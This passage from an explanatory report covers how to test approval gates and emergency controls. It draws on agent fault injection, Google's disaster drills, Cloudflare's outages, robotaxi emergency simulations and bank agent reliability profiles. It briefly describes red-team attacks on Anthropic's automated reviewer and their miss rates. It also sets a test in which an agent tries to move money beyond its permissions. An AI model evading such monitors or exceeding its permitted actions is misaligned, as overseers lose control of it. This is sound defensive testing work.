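The testers should run each of these once with a yes and once with a no, as Deng and colleagues did. They should also cut the link at every stage, because the right response depends on when the link fails. For example, the bank may have already paid, with only its confirmation missing.

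*ZeroGate* tests that case and a crash just after the gate has saved its decision. In another test, eight processes competed for a quota of three actions, and the gate admitted three and denied five. Each scenario has only one recorded run, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails. The tests did not cover power loss, damaged storage or a compromised host computer.

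*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) shows how to measure frequency. It injected 23 kinds of fault into a six-part AI system and ran each one 100 times with and without each candidate protection. It measured how many components the fault reached, what share of simultaneous requests it affected, and how long detection and recovery took. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) separately records whether a fault occurred, whether the system detected it and whether the system responded. These separate records matter for a gate that fails closed. If the gate blocks a payment only because it has crashed, the money is safe, but nobody may know that the gate needs repair.

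General tests of agents can miss the faults that matter most for approval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that injects seven types of fault. Timeouts, server errors, refused connections and rate-limit errors make up 90% of the injected faults, and the rest are incomplete, garbled or empty replies. The empty replies are a useful test because a badly written approval gate may treat them as consent. But none of the seven types is a well-formed but wrong answer, so testers of an approval system have to add mistaken and forged approvals themselves.

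### Drills that include the people

A company has to rehearse with its staff, because software tests can't reveal that the only person with a key is on holiday. Google has long run an annual exercise in which it breaks live systems and keeps key people from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters in California. The system for tracking internal approvals correctly switched to another site, but all the critical approvers were at headquarters, and only they could appoint others.

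In another exercise, a data centre on backup generators had to buy a large amount of diesel without its usual approvers. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead, they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. This shows that people under pressure will look for a way around an approval step when nobody responds, so a drill should count workarounds as well as blocked requests.

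Google also tested what happens when too many requests arrive. Bort, in Business Insider, describes a scenario in which a meteor strike stranded employees around the world. The organizers sent the personnel department many unusual questions, such as whether it would approve a $15,000 flight home.

An approval system can also block its own repair. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that security controls kept the company's engineers from the tools they needed during two outages in late 2025. Some of its internal systems depended on services that had failed. Cloudflare reports that it has since built backup routes to authorization for 18 important services, and that more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. A backup route needs its own protection, since an attacker may find it easier to use than the main one.

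Drills on live systems can cause the damage they are meant to prevent. Google's exercises have led to accidental outages and some lost revenue. The organizers require a plan for reversing each test and keep experts in a command centre to stop any test that goes wrong. They also excuse any service already known to be unable to survive a test, but record it as having failed.

### Emergency simulations for robotaxis

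A company can't rehearse a citywide emergency alone, because the outcome also depends on its competitors, the police, the fire service and the mobile network. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) propose that emergency officials and regulators require robotaxi companies, and companies that supply automated driving for private cars, to take part in simulations of different emergencies.

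The simulations would test how the companies cope with lost connections, staff shortages and abnormal roads. Walker Smith and Wansley ask whether robotaxis would still work if thousands of officers were directing traffic by hand at hundreds of junctions, if water covered the roads, or if remote assistants were overwhelmed. Regulators need to know whether cars that stopped in these conditions would block an evacuation.

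The proposal predates San Francisco's blackout, which then supplied a small example of an overwhelmed remote staff. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Wansley repeated the call afterwards. In a Reuters story that Insurance Journal republished, Philip Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Koopman has also suggested a full-dress rehearsal on San Francisco's streets, according to Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

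A computer simulation and a street rehearsal would reveal different faults. A simulation can model 3,000 cars losing contact at once without endangering anyone, but it relies on assumptions about how the cars and staff behave. A rehearsal with 50 cars can check whether staff answer the hotline and whether firefighters can move a stopped car. Officials could use the rehearsal to correct the simulation, for example by replacing an assumed 20-second handling time with the time staff actually took.

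Walker Smith and Wansley argue that companies will prepare too little if left alone, since spare vehicles cost money and sit idle on ordinary days. Much of their plan concerns having enough vehicles for an evacuation, and it sets no pass mark for behaviour during an outage. Regulators would have to add one, such as a limit on how long a car may block a lane or a fire crew's request may wait. They should also test companies with an unannounced outage, because a company that knows the date can put extra staff on duty.

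### Turning the results into a claim

Banks face a similar problem when they must convince a regulator or customer that an agent is under control. Hsu and colleagues, working with the non-profit MLCommons, propose that each deployed agent have a *reliability profile*. It describes how much the agent does without a person, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

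A test can disprove each part of the profile. The profile fails if the agent keeps working outside its permitted area, or if a control appears in the bank's documents but not in the running system. It also contains *floors*, pass-or-fail conditions like Zabolotnii's mandatory checks. In one example, an agent that sorts out payment problems may read records and draft replies but may not move money. If it tries to, the gate should block and record the attempt.

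The test plan includes network failures, out-of-date data and people who are slow to take over. If an agent hands difficult cases to a person, testers would measure how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If an agent acts with no one available, testers would check that it can stop, limit the damage and recover.

To test reviewers, the bank would plant wrong proposals. It would also record how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they edit or reject one. If reviewers approve by reflex, the profile must describe the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues admit that nobody has established where to set these limits, and that employers could misuse the tests to punish staff.

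If a manager catches 20 of 25 planted forgeries, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. Even 59% is above the 30% needed to make asking worthwhile in the earlier example, so 25 forgeries are enough to show that asking this manager is worthwhile, but too few to show whether they are better than a manager who caught 18.

A profile has one of three levels of assurance, depending on whether the bank has only described its controls, tested them itself or had an independent assessor test them. Profiles at every level are temporary. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a profile lasts one month, or until someone changes the model, its tools or its controls. An approval system that passed in March may behave differently in April if a supplier has updated the model.

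A pass also applies only to the kinds of failure that the testers tried. After outside testers attacked Anthropic's automated reviewer and the company strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were artificial, so 7% isn't the miss rate in real use. Similarly, cutting the link at random shows only how the system handles accidental outages. To learn how it handles a thief, testers must be free to send a forged invoice and choose when the manager stops answering.
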